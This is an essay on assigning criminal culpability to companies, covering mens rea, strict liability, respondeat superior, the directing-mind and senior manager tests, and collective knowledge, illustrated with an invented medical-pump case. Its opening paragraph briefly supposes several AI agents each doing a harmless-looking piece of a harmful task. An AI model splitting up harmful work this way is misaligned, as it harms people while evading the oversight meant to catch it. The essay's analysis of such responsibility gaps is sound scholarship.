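# Assigning culpability to companies and AI systems when no single person intended the harm

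## Guilty minds, companies and harm that nobody intended

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company of a crime, separately from the people who work for it. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and a company has no mind apart from the minds of its people. Often some employee lied or paid a bribe, and the court can start from that person. Convicting the company is harder when its work kills someone and every employee involved was honest and reasonably careful. A similar difficulty can arise when several AI agents each carry out a harmless-looking piece of a harmful task, or when a dangerous decision at an AI developer passes through many departments.

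### Act and mind

A crime generally consists of a forbidden act and a "mental element" that justifies punishment (Foster, 2021, *Mens Rea*). Lawyers call the act the *actus reus* and the mental element the *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind".

The actus reus can include more than an act. In the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, the elements of an offence can include conduct, the circumstances around it (such as an existing marriage in bigamy) and its result (such as a death in homicide). Failing to act can also be enough, but only where the offence expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures have borrowed from it. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five US states whose rules on culpability show its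 influence.

The Code has four levels of mens rea, which Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) ranks from most to least culpable. The driving examples below for the top three levels come from that opinion. A driver who reverses without looking is an example of the fourth.

| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intention | Consciously wants the result | A driver steers at a hated neighbour, hoping to hit him |
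| Knowledge | Is aware that the result is practically certain, wanted or not | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver speeds through a crowded area |
| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but is not | A driver reverses past a school gate without looking |

The lower half of the table matters most for harm that nobody intended. A reckless person has seen the danger. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described recklessness as a "deliberate decision to endanger another", and treated negligence as an objective standard that depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, regardless of what the defendant thought. The danger need not be likely, so the speeding driver can be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half.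 Ordinary carelessness does not amount to negligence in the Code's sense, because both recklessness and negligence require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

Several rules in the *Model Penal Code* bear on companies. The prosecution must prove the required state of mind for every material element of the offence, so knowing only some of the facts that make an act criminal is not enough. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it does not exist. This last rule covers people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it.

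### Crimes that need no guilty mind

Some offences carry strict liability, which means the prosecution does not have to prove any mental state. The trade magazine *Food Quality & Safety* gives the example of speeding, where a driver who had no idea how fast the car was going is still guilty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, these offences usually involve things such as explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that people should realise they are likely to be regulated.

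The classic American case is *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Dotterweich, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a public that could not protect itself. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly impute it to a person with no consciousness of wrongdoing. The Court went further in *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned the president of a national food chain, and said that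 an officer with enough authority must seek out and remedy violations and put policies in place to prevent them.

Strict liability offences are easy to apply to companies because no one has to prove a guilty mind. A company can ship a mislabelled drug as readily as a person can, but the public learns very little about blame from the conviction. Tigar (1990), in *It Does the Crime But Not the Time*, notes that most such offences are minor and lead to fines, and that private lawsuits or civil proceedings could often redress the harm as well. American policy has recently moved in the same direction. The White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order of May 2025, repeats an older judicial remark that strict liability offences are "generally disfavored" and directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead.

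### The company as a person in law

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. People have long disputed whether it can also be a criminal. Tigar recounts that Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is supposed to have asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Chief Justice Holt wrote in a 1701 note that a corporation cannot be indicted but its members can.

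American law had abandoned that position by 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad company in the *New York Central* case. Federal law now defines "person" in statutes to include corporations. Lederman (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, dates the end of continental European resistance to the late twentieth century, after the Council of Europe recommended in 1988 that its members adopt the Anglo-American approach. American criminal law adopted the fiction that corporations are people in order to hold them accountable, according to Diamantis (2016) in *Corporate Criminal Minds*.

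Tigar points out that a definition of "person" shows only whether a prosecutor might charge a company, not when it would be right to do so. Since a company acts only through human beings, a court also needs a rule of attribution, under which the act or mental state of one party counts as that of another. Attributing acts is fairly natural. When a warehouse worker loads a crate, for example, the company has shipped the goods. States of mind are harder to attribute because, as Connor Elliott observes in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a corporation has no "single, unitary mind" in which to look for knowledge or intention, and different employees may know different things.

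### Causing, paying and deserving blame

People easily confuse three questions about a harm: who caused it, who must pay for it, and who is culpable, meaning blameworthy for a wrong. Suppose a delivery driver glances at a phone and hits a cyclist. The driver's glance and the cyclist's innocent choice of that street are both causes of the injury. The employer will probably have to pay damages even if it hired carefully and trained its drivers well, though in that case only the driver is culpable.

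A criminal conviction is supposed to require culpability. Tigar relies here on the legal scholar Henry Hart, who defined a crime as conduct that will incur the "formal and solemn pronouncement of the moral condemnation of the community". If Hart is right, the size and power of companies are not enough to justify convicting them. The damage a large firm can do is a good reason to make it pay, but condemning it requires fault. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that even if organisations are not moral agents, the state can still fine them and condemn their behaviour, and the fine will compensate and deter just as well. This works for compensation but does not answer Hart's concern, because if a society condemns when nobody and nothing was at fault, its condemnation means less when someone is.

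### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands, and it applies equally to companies.

On the standard view that Thompson sets out, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, dozens of people may each contribute slightly to a harm without knowing enough to be responsible for it. When this is true of everyone involved, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems blameworthy although no person meets the conditions for blame.

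Thompson thinks such gaps are rarer than organisations like to suggest. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because everyone involved could offer it, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so executives cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise argue that some writers have been too quick to conclude that there are harms for which no individual could in principle be responsible.

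An inquiry may also decline to blame individuals for reasons other than their innocence. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual in its 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". That reason was political, and Thompson considers the decision a serious drawback.

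Yet he concedes that after an inquiry has given every official a proper share of responsibility, the harm may still be far larger than all the shares together. His remedy is to look at who designed the organisation, or failed to redesign it once its defects could be seen. But there were often many designers too, and some have since left. So he would also name particular people in advance to oversee the structure. This gives the next inquiry somewhere to start, but it helps less with harm that has already happened.

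### The pump example

An invented case can show how legal rules differ on the same facts. A company makes a medical pump. One of its engineers knows that the pump misreads in the cold, and a salesperson knows that one hospital keeps the pump in a cold room. A certifying officer who knows neither fact signs a certificate stating that the pump is safe in that room. The pump misreads and a patient dies.

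In this example, all three did their jobs with ordinary care. The engineer had no reason to think anyone used the pump in the cold, the salesperson had no reason to think cold mattered, and the officer made the checks the job required. The example leaves open why nobody connected the two facts.

Two possible charges are knowingly issuing a false safety certificate and causing death by recklessness or gross negligence. The officer issued the certificate without knowing it was false. The engineer and the salesperson each had half of the information that would have shown this, but neither signed anything. Nobody was reckless, because nobody saw the danger and so nobody consciously disregarded it. Assuming they all took ordinary care, nobody was grossly negligent either. The engineer's and the salesperson's silences are also omissions, which count only if they had a legal duty to speak. No individual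 is therefore guilty of either crime, although all three helped to cause the death and the company may well have to pay the patient's family.

A strict liability offence of supplying an unsafe device would apply to the company in the same way whatever the reason for the failure. But the reason seems to matter, as two variants of the case show.

In **variant (a)**, the firm never built a channel for defect reports, so the engineer had nowhere to send the finding. Thompson's recommendation to describe the outcome more narrowly helps here, because it may be easier to say who is responsible for the missing channel, even if no one can say who is responsible for the death. Still, successive managers may each have assumed that the channel was someone else's job, and each manager's lapse may fall well short of the gross deviation that criminal negligence requires.

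In **variant (b)**, managers kept the teams apart to stop awkward facts about the products from reaching the people who had to act on them. Elliott describes the danger that a management that wants to avoid criminal liability can divide its staff so that no employee ever has full knowledge. The managers look guilty, but it is not obvious what they are guilty of. Under the rule about high probability, they might count as knowing if they suspected that this pump was unsafe in this room. If they suspected only that some product would hurt somebody sooner or later, recklessness fits better. None of the managers signed anything, and the person who did was innocent.

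Most people will think the company is more to blame in variant (a) than in the basic case, and much more to blame in variant (b). But the engineer, the salesperson and the officer do and know the same things in all three versions, so a rule based only on their actions and knowledge would give the same result in each.

Lawmakers and scholars have considered three ways to establish a company's guilt. A court can find an employee or director who had a guilty mind and attribute that state of mind to the company. It can combine the mental states of many people, so that the company is treated as knowing both what an engineer knew and what a salesperson knew. Or it can find fault in the organisation's own policies, systems and management. Diamantis proposes a version of this third approach in which jurors consider the firm as a whole and infer its state of mind from its conduct and circumstances,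 much as they do with a human defendant. The missing channel in variant (a) and the separated teams in variant (b) would then be evidence about the company, regardless of what any one employee had in mind.

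## Liability through one guilty person: respondeat superior and the directing mind

The traditional way to convict a company is to find a person inside it who committed the crime and count that person's act and state of mind as the company's own. US federal courts accept almost any employee for this purpose. English courts accepted only the few people at the top until Parliament widened the group, first in 2023 and again in 2026.

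### Respondeat superior

*Respondeat superior* is Latin for "let the master answer". The rule comes from the law of torts, or civil wrongs, where an employer pays for harm that its workers do on the job. A prosecutor who relies on it must show that an employee or agent of the company committed the offence, acted within the scope of the job, and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

Courts read these requirements broadly. Even a junior employee's offence can make the company liable. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Armour & Co* (1948), the offenders were mostly salesmen who broke regulations in their routine work, and the court quoted an earlier opinion that drew no distinction between officers and lesser agents. The benefit requirement has almost disappeared. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (Thomas, 2021) says that courts now ask only whether the company could have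 gained from the conduct in some way, not whether it did.

The rule entered federal criminal law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The Elkins Act of 1903 made it a crime for railroads to give some customers secret discounts. The published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds for most of the period at issue. The railroad's traffic managers privately agreed to charge one Detroit dealer 18 cents because they feared that the dealer would otherwise ship by water. The railroad collected the full rate on each shipment and later refunded the difference. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, and the company. The fines totaled $6,000 for Pomeroy and $108,000 for the company.

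The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent stockholders, since neither they nor the board had authorised a crime or could legally have done so. The Court replied that in tort a company already had to pay for what its agents did within the scope of their employment, even against express orders. These managers had authority to set rates, so it was "only a step farther" to treat their offence as the company's. The Court also reasoned that nearly all interstate commerce was in corporate hands, and that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the railroads kept the benefit.

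Smith (2022) calls this a "remarkably unreasoned decision". That is a little harsh, since the Court explained quite well why fining railroads would be useful. But it did not explain why a company deserves condemnation for a crime its board never approved, and a rule about who must pay damages does not settle who is culpable. The omission mattered little in this case because the people with power over rates had used it, and the company's money, to win business for the company.

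Thomas points out that Congress had written the rule attributing employees' acts to their company into the Elkins Act, so the Court was applying a statute, not announcing a general principle. Lower courts then applied the rule to statutes that contained no such wording. By 1943 the Supreme Court treated an explicit provision as unnecessary.

### When the employee disobeys

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) shows how little a company's efforts to prevent a crime affect its liability. Hotels, restaurants and suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions. The association asked suppliers to give it one per cent of the money they made from sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to favour suppliers that paid and buy less from those that did not. The hotels' agreement was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main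 American antitrust statute.

Western International Hotels brought the appeal, despite the name of the case. Its president testified that such pressure on suppliers was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent admitted receiving the instructions and threatening a supplier anyway, out of anger and personal pique.

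The appeals court upheld the company's conviction. It reasoned that antitrust violations are usually committed for profit and that owners press managers for profit. Employees under that pressure are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law very seriously. In a large, decentralised business, the individuals responsible are also hard to find, and the company keeps the gains. The court therefore expected corporate liability to push owners and managers to make their staff comply.

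This is a sensible account of antitrust crime in general, but it fits the purchasing agent badly because he acted on a grudge. The court added that a company could not clear itself by giving instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The rule it announced has no exception for companies with serious enforcement, though that wording might suggest one. The court tied its reasoning to the Sherman Act, most of whose offences require no specific intent. Thomas cites two later decisions in which another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, also upheld convictions for conduct that company policy prohibited.

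The Ninth Circuit rejected the company's argument that evidence about the hotel's manager should not count against the company because the jury had acquitted him. It held that an employee's acts within the scope of the job bind the company, whether or not they would be enough to convict the employee. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that somebody committed the offence, but they do not need to convict that person.

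Most American states use a narrower rule for many offences, taken from the *Model Penal Code*. The company is generally liable only if a "high managerial agent" committed the offence, or if the board or such an agent authorised or recklessly tolerated it. An offence by a salesman acting alone would not make the company liable.

### The directing mind

English common law set the bar higher still. Under the identification doctrine, a prosecutor had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", as the law firm DWF describes the old position in *lowering the threshold of corporate liability*.

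In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco branch advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the marked-down packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with packets at the normal price and the branch manager failed to notice. A customer who asked for the lower price had to pay a shilling more. The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made the misleading offer an offence without proof of a guilty mind, but a company had a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and the fault lay with "another person".

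The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether the branch manager was another person or was, in law, Tesco. It held that he was another person and quashed the conviction. Lord Reid explained that the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers act *as* the company, whereas someone in the manager's position only acts for it.

The result seems fair, because Tesco ran hundreds of shops and had a proper system for supervising them, and Parliament had chosen to excuse careful companies. The same test caused problems when courts applied it to offences such as fraud. There it protected companies whether or not they had been careful, since only the offender's rank mattered.

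The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian's chief investment officer and another manager used funds under the company's control to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required a substantial shareholder to disclose its holding as soon as it knew it had one. The chief investment officer knew about the stake, but Meridian's board did not.

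Lord Hoffmann held that Meridian knew as well. He thought the phrase "directing mind" could mislead, and that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under the particular statute. If only the board's knowledge counted here, a company could avoid disclosure by having its directors monitor its investment managers as little as possible. But he warned that an employee's knowledge would not count for every purpose.

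*Meridian* works well for a disclosure rule with an obvious purpose. It is less helpful for fraud or theft, because Parliament defined those crimes with human beings in mind, and their wording gives little indication of which officers should count as the company. *Meridian* was also a regulatory case, not a prosecution.

The Barclays litigation showed how narrow the older test could still be. During the 2008 financial crisis, the bank raised billions of pounds from investors, including Qatar. The Serious Fraud Office charged the bank and four former executives in 2017, alleging that Barclays had secretly paid Qatar about £322 million in extra fees disguised as payments for advice. The Crown Court dismissed the charges against the bank in 2018, and the High Court refused to reinstate them later that year.

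The alleged wrongdoers included the chief executive, and the prosecution also relied on the role of the finance director. Lord Justice Davis held that even these two were not the bank's directing mind for the deals. The board and one of its committees had kept the final say over the fundraising, and the prosecution did not allege that either knew of any dishonesty. The ruling did not depend on whether the executives were innocent. Courts and juries later acquitted all four defendants, the chief executive in 2019 and the other three in 2020.

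### Why the doctrine favours large firms

In a small firm, the owner may negotiate the contract, sign the invoice and send the goods. If the owner defrauds a customer, the company is guilty too, because the owner is its directing mind. In a large firm, the board sets targets and approves budgets, while people several levels down deal with customers and machinery. Those people are the ones likely to commit the offence, but they are too junior to be the company's directing mind.

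In 1994, OLL, a small business that ran outdoor activities, became the first company convicted of manslaughter by an English court, after four teenagers died on one of its canoeing trips. The managing director was so closely involved in running its activity centre that his gross negligence was plainly the company's as well. A director of a national chain of such centres would probably have known much less about any one trip.

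Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, observes that even when a large firm's crime begins at the top, senior managers often neither commit the offence nor assist it. They may still bear serious responsibility for the culture they encouraged or for poor policing within the firm. *Barclays* gave large firms another advantage. A firm with an elaborate committee structure can argue that no executive had full authority over the transaction, an argument unavailable to a company with one director.

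### The senior manager test

Parliament responded with section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which came into force in December 2023 (Sheeran, *Are UK businesses now liable for any crimes committed by senior managers?*). The section made an organisation guilty when a "senior manager", acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, committed one of a list of economic crimes such as fraud, bribery or money laundering.

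Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed the 2023 version of the test, which covered only listed offences, and applies the test to any offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and section 250 came into force on 29 June 2026.

A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The test covers partnerships as well as companies. It does not apply if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself.

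The effect on the older cases is fairly easy to predict. A chief executive who committed fraud while raising money for a bank would make the bank guilty, whatever powers the board had kept. Tesco's branch manager probably still would not count, because one shop among hundreds is hardly a substantial part of the business. Many people, such as heads of regional offices or product lines, fall between these two cases. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), advises that a person's real influence over decisions will matter more than their job title.

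Britain has also taken on some of the problems of the American rule. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq explains that prosecutors do not have to show that the organisation authorised, encouraged or knew of the conduct. Osborne Clarke adds that good compliance is no defence, and that a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its own manager's crime. The directing-mind test remains an alternative route to conviction, but both routes still need one person who committed the offence.

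### Too broad and too narrow

Critics have long complained that too many companies are convicted under respondeat superior. Thomas agrees, but argues that the doctrine's failure to cover other companies is a worse fault. His argument depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

Thomas starts from the view that if the law punishes companies at all, it should do so roughly where people would blame the organisation rather than individuals within it. He cites psychological research in which people judge tightly knit groups much as they judge individuals. This research is evidence of how people assign blame, and people can blame things that do not deserve it. Thomas accepts this, and says that if organisations cannot deserve blame, corporate criminal law should be abolished.

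That is a reasonable way to limit the question, but another part of Thomas's evidence casts doubt on the standard. People tend to blame a group less once they can see a culprit inside it, and he describes how firms exploit this by offering a scapegoat. The law should be careful about following the public's verdict on a company if a press release about one bad employee can change it.

The claim that the rule is too broad is easier to defend. One disobedient employee can make a company guilty even if it forbade the offence, trained its staff and monitored them. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California* (1998), an employee diverted company money for a politician's benefit, and an appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the company was a victim of the scheme. Some "rogue" employees are products of their workplace, and Thomas cites the legal philosopher David Luban,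 who thinks companies sometimes deserve blame for a climate that encourages such behaviour. But the criticism stands, because the rule does not distinguish those companies from diligent ones.

Thomas argues that the rule is too narrow because it misses crimes whose elements are split among different people, and crimes in which nobody can work out who contributed what. He imagines a board that votes to bribe a foreign official by buying the official's private business. No single director can pass a vote, so on his reading no individual has committed the act. But he concedes that prosecutors could probably charge each director with conspiracy, or find the employee who later transferred the money.

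Some of Thomas's real cases are open to a similar reply. DocX, a company that processed foreclosures, forged or invented over a million documents before the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas describes managers who gave the instructions and employees who did the forging, as though the guilty mind and the guilty act belonged to different people. But the president of DocX designed the scheme and later pleaded guilty. Criminal law has long treated a person who orders a forgery as guilty of it, so a court could attribute the president's crime to the company.

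This leaves a smaller gap: cases in which nobody gave the order and nobody knew enough to be guilty. Most federal courts have declined to fill it by adding up what different employees know, although a 1987 decision about the Bank of New England seemed to allow this. Thomas expects machine learning to make such cases more common, because firms will increasingly act on outputs that no employee can trace to anyone's decision.

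Thomas's boldest claim is that requiring one guilty person works worst where the case for blaming the organisation is strongest. Large firms divide work among many people, which makes them efficient but also means that one person is unlikely to satisfy every element of a crime. Thomas notes that most corporate prosecutions in the United States are against organisations with fifty or fewer employees. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the great majority of firms are that small and small firms have less money for lawyers. He warns against reading too much into it, and says that direct evidence is scarce because prosecutors rarely explain why they do not bring a case.

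Two of his own examples ended in convictions. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, which killed eleven workers. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a wildfire in 2018, having failed for more than fifteen years to inspect the equipment that started it. Both companies were convicted for failures of the whole organisation, but because they pleaded guilty, neither case tested whether prosecutors could have proved every element against one employee at trial. Prosecutors also charged two supervisors on the BP rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges.

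Thomas concludes that an overly narrow rule is a more serious problem than an overly broad one because it is harder to correct. Strict mens rea requirements and prosecutorial discretion can limit the effect of a broad rule, but prosecutors cannot lawfully secure the conviction of a company that a narrow rule excludes. He would consider basing liability directly on the organisation's fault or letting a jury combine the elements of a crime from several employees. He admits that the second option would replace a narrow rule with a broad one.

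He is right that the two errors call for different remedies, but that does not show that an overly narrow rule does more harm than an overly broad one. Criminal law has traditionally preferred to let some guilty defendants go rather than convict innocent ones. The better-supported conclusion is that one employee's guilt is a poor measure of a company's guilt, whichever error is more common.

### The pump example under both rules

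The pump company is not guilty under either rule. The certifying officer signs certificates as part of the job and for the company's benefit, so under respondeat superior the company would be liable for any crime the officer committed in doing so. But in the basic case none of the three employees is guilty of false certification or of causing the death, so there is no crime to attribute to the company.

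The identification doctrine adds a further obstacle, because none of the three is likely to be senior enough to count as the company. The senior manager test lowers the seniority required, but a prosecutor would still need a senior manager who had committed an offence.

The outcome can change if someone in the story is guilty. The last row of the table covers the case where the officer knew the pump was unsafe in that room.

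| Version of the case | Respondeat superior | Directing mind | Senior manager test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| (a) No channel for defect reports | Not guilty, unless one manager was grossly negligent | Not guilty, unless that manager was at the very top | Not guilty, unless that manager was senior |
| (b) Managers kept the teams apart | Guilty if one manager's own conduct and state of mind made up a crime | Guilty only if that manager was at the very top | Guilty if that manager was senior |
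| Officer knew the certificate was false | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Depends on the officer's role |

Under respondeat superior, the company in the last row is guilty even if it had an excellent system for reporting defects and had told the officer never to sign without checking it. The company in variant (a), which most people would blame more, had no such system, but it is not guilty as long as everyone was honestly ignorant and no manager was grossly careless.

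In variant (b), a prosecutor has to choose one manager and prove what that manager did and foresaw. If a manager suspected that this pump was unsafe in this room and arranged for the unsuspecting officer to certify it, a court could convict the manager and, under respondeat superior, the company. A manager who never asked about particular products is harder to convict. The separation of the teams would have kept the details from that manager, as intended, and so would protect the company as well.

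## Adding up what employees know: the collective knowledge doctrine

The pump company escapes conviction under respondeat superior and the directing-mind test because no single employee committed a crime. The collective knowledge doctrine is an American attempt to deal with such cases. It treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know through their jobs, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that any one person knew everything. Some courts have approved the doctrine, but few convictions, if any, have depended on it.

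### The Bank of New England case

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank that wilfully failed to report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

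James McDonough was a regular customer at one of the bank's branches. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984 he handed a teller two to four cheques, each made out to cash for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total in a single sum, which always exceeded $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that the rules did not clearly cover a customer who used several small cheques. The court disagreed, because the rules defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash and each withdrawal involved only one transfer.

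Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. McDonough and both tellers were acquitted on every charge, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it knew of the duty to report and specifically intended to disobey it. The trial judge explained that the bank knew of the duty if any one employee knew of it through the job. The judge added that employees' knowledge could be combined, so that if "Employee A knows one facet" of the requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all".

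She instructed the jury separately on wilfulness. It could find that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". On indifference, she told jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it, how it had responded to warnings, and whether it had carried out its own policies.

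The bank objected that a jury could now convict a company for carelessly maintaining a poor communications network. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide knowledge into small parts, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts. It quoted *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), in which a federal trial court had refused to let a trucking company plead innocence by arguing that no one person had all the information.

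This reply shows why prosecutors need a rule like this against large companies, but it does not really answer the bank's objection. Under it, a company whose staff honestly failed to talk to each other would still count as knowing. The instruction on wilfulness protected the bank better, since flagrant indifference is much worse than poor communication.

### Whether the conviction needed the doctrine

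The evidence suggests that nobody had to combine one employee's knowledge of McDonough's withdrawals with another's knowledge of the reporting rule. The two head tellers knew about the withdrawals and also knew that the bank had to report large cash transactions. An internal memo of May 1983 had told all head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions that came to more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both women.

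There was also direct evidence of intent. Another teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the appeals court seems to have relied on respondeat superior, despite what it wrote about collective knowledge.

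Wong described only one deliberate failure, but the bank was guilty of 31. The jury had also acquitted Murphy, although, as in the Hilton case, an employer can be convicted even if its employee is acquitted. For the other withdrawals, the court pointed to the bank's indifference. Staff thought McDonough's behaviour was unusual, guessed that he was a bookmaker and suspected him of arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports, yet they did not ask whether the bank should report them. The jury did not have to say whether it relied on deliberate failure or indifference, but it could have convicted the bank on either basis without adding together what different employees knew.

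Later accounts sometimes make the case sound like a purer example of collective knowledge than it was. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) describes tellers who separately cashed cheques for one customer while a different employee knew the reporting rule. But the court's opinion describes a single teller paying out a single sum on each occasion.

The same court had dealt with more scattered knowledge two years earlier, in *United States v. Anzalone*. A customer of another bank had bought three cheques for $8,500 each on one day, from three tellers at two branches, and nine more cheques on other days. The court said that the bank had committed no crime by failing to report these purchases, because it did not know that the customer was splitting them up. The court did not add together what the tellers knew. The comparison is imperfect, since the government had lumped all the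 purchases together and the court never decided whether the three same-day purchases alone were reportable.

### Facts and conclusions

People who discuss collective knowledge often run together three different claims:

1. **Adding facts.** A company knows each fact that any employee knows through the job.
2. **Drawing conclusions.** It also knows whatever follows from those facts when they are put together.
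3. **Collective intent.** If it knew all this and went ahead, it intended the wrong.

In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, Diamantis shows that there is a large gap between adding up facts and drawing conclusions from them. Suppose a teller at one branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500. A teller at another branch knows that a customer, who happens to be the same person, withdrew $5,500 there. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. If the bank knows only what its employees know, it knows these three facts but not that it has to file a report, because nobody has worked that out.

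Someone would have to add the two sums, compare the total with the limit, and notice that the two customers were the same person. None of the three employees knows that the customers were the same person, so the three facts they do know may not be enough, and the bank would have to find this fourth fact by comparing its records.

Diamantis calls the version that only adds facts "toothless". It rarely helps a prosecutor, because nobody has usually worked out the fact that makes the conduct criminal. He argues that courts recite this version and then apply a much stronger one, in which the company also knows what follows from those facts. The passage the First Circuit took from *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* seems to use the stronger version, since it describes a hypothetical individual who receives all the information and grasps "its full import".

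The stronger version sets no clear limit on the conclusions it attributes to a company. An unlimited number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, and a company that knew them all would be what philosophers call logically omniscient. No human being meets that standard. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic, for example, without knowing the answer to every sum. But it would be just as odd to attribute no conclusions at all. A person who knows they have a work call and a dentist's appointment, both at one o'clock, almost certainly knows that the two clash.

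When the defendant is a person, a jury can decide whether that person made the connection. An engineer who knew that the pump failed in the cold and knew about the cold room might still never have put the two facts together. A jury that believed this would have to find that the engineer did not know the pump was unsafe there. A court that automatically attributes the conclusion to a company therefore treats the company more harshly than a person who knew all the same facts.

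### From knowledge to intent

Many serious offences require more than knowledge. If an offence must be wilful, prosecutors usually have to prove an intention to break the law, and American courts have been much less willing to piece that together from different employees. In *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a federal court in New York accepted that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge, but held that this does not give the company a culpable state of mind that "is possessed by no single employee". In a 1990 case about LBS Bank, a Pennsylvania court likewise accepted that knowledge could be aggregated but specific intent could not.

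There is good reason to treat knowledge and intention differently. Facts known to different people can be combined to reveal something that none of them knew alone. An intention is an aim that somebody has settled on, so combining what the members of a group knew does not create a bad aim if none of them had one. A board can adopt an aim by voting for it, but it cannot decide to ignore a danger that nobody has noticed.

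Courts have resisted the doctrine in two civil cases under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Nyquist and colleagues give an example loosely based on one of them, *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River* (2003). One employee certifies to a government agency that a contractor has no conflict of interest. Another knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee knowingly made one. In the real case, the Fourth Circuit rejected an argument for a jury instruction that would have let jurors combine "pieces of 'innocent' knowledge" into a guilty state of mind.

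The District of Columbia's federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). It held that collective knowledge was an inappropriate way to prove the state of mind the Act required, because it would impose heavy penalties for a loose kind of constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that a court attributes to someone who did not have it. The court would not let a plaintiff combine pieces of information held by officials who had never been in contact. The Act requires only that the defendant acted knowingly, and the defendant risked a financial penalty rather than a conviction. If scattered knowledge is too weak a basis for a financial penalty, it is hard to see why it should support a felony conviction.

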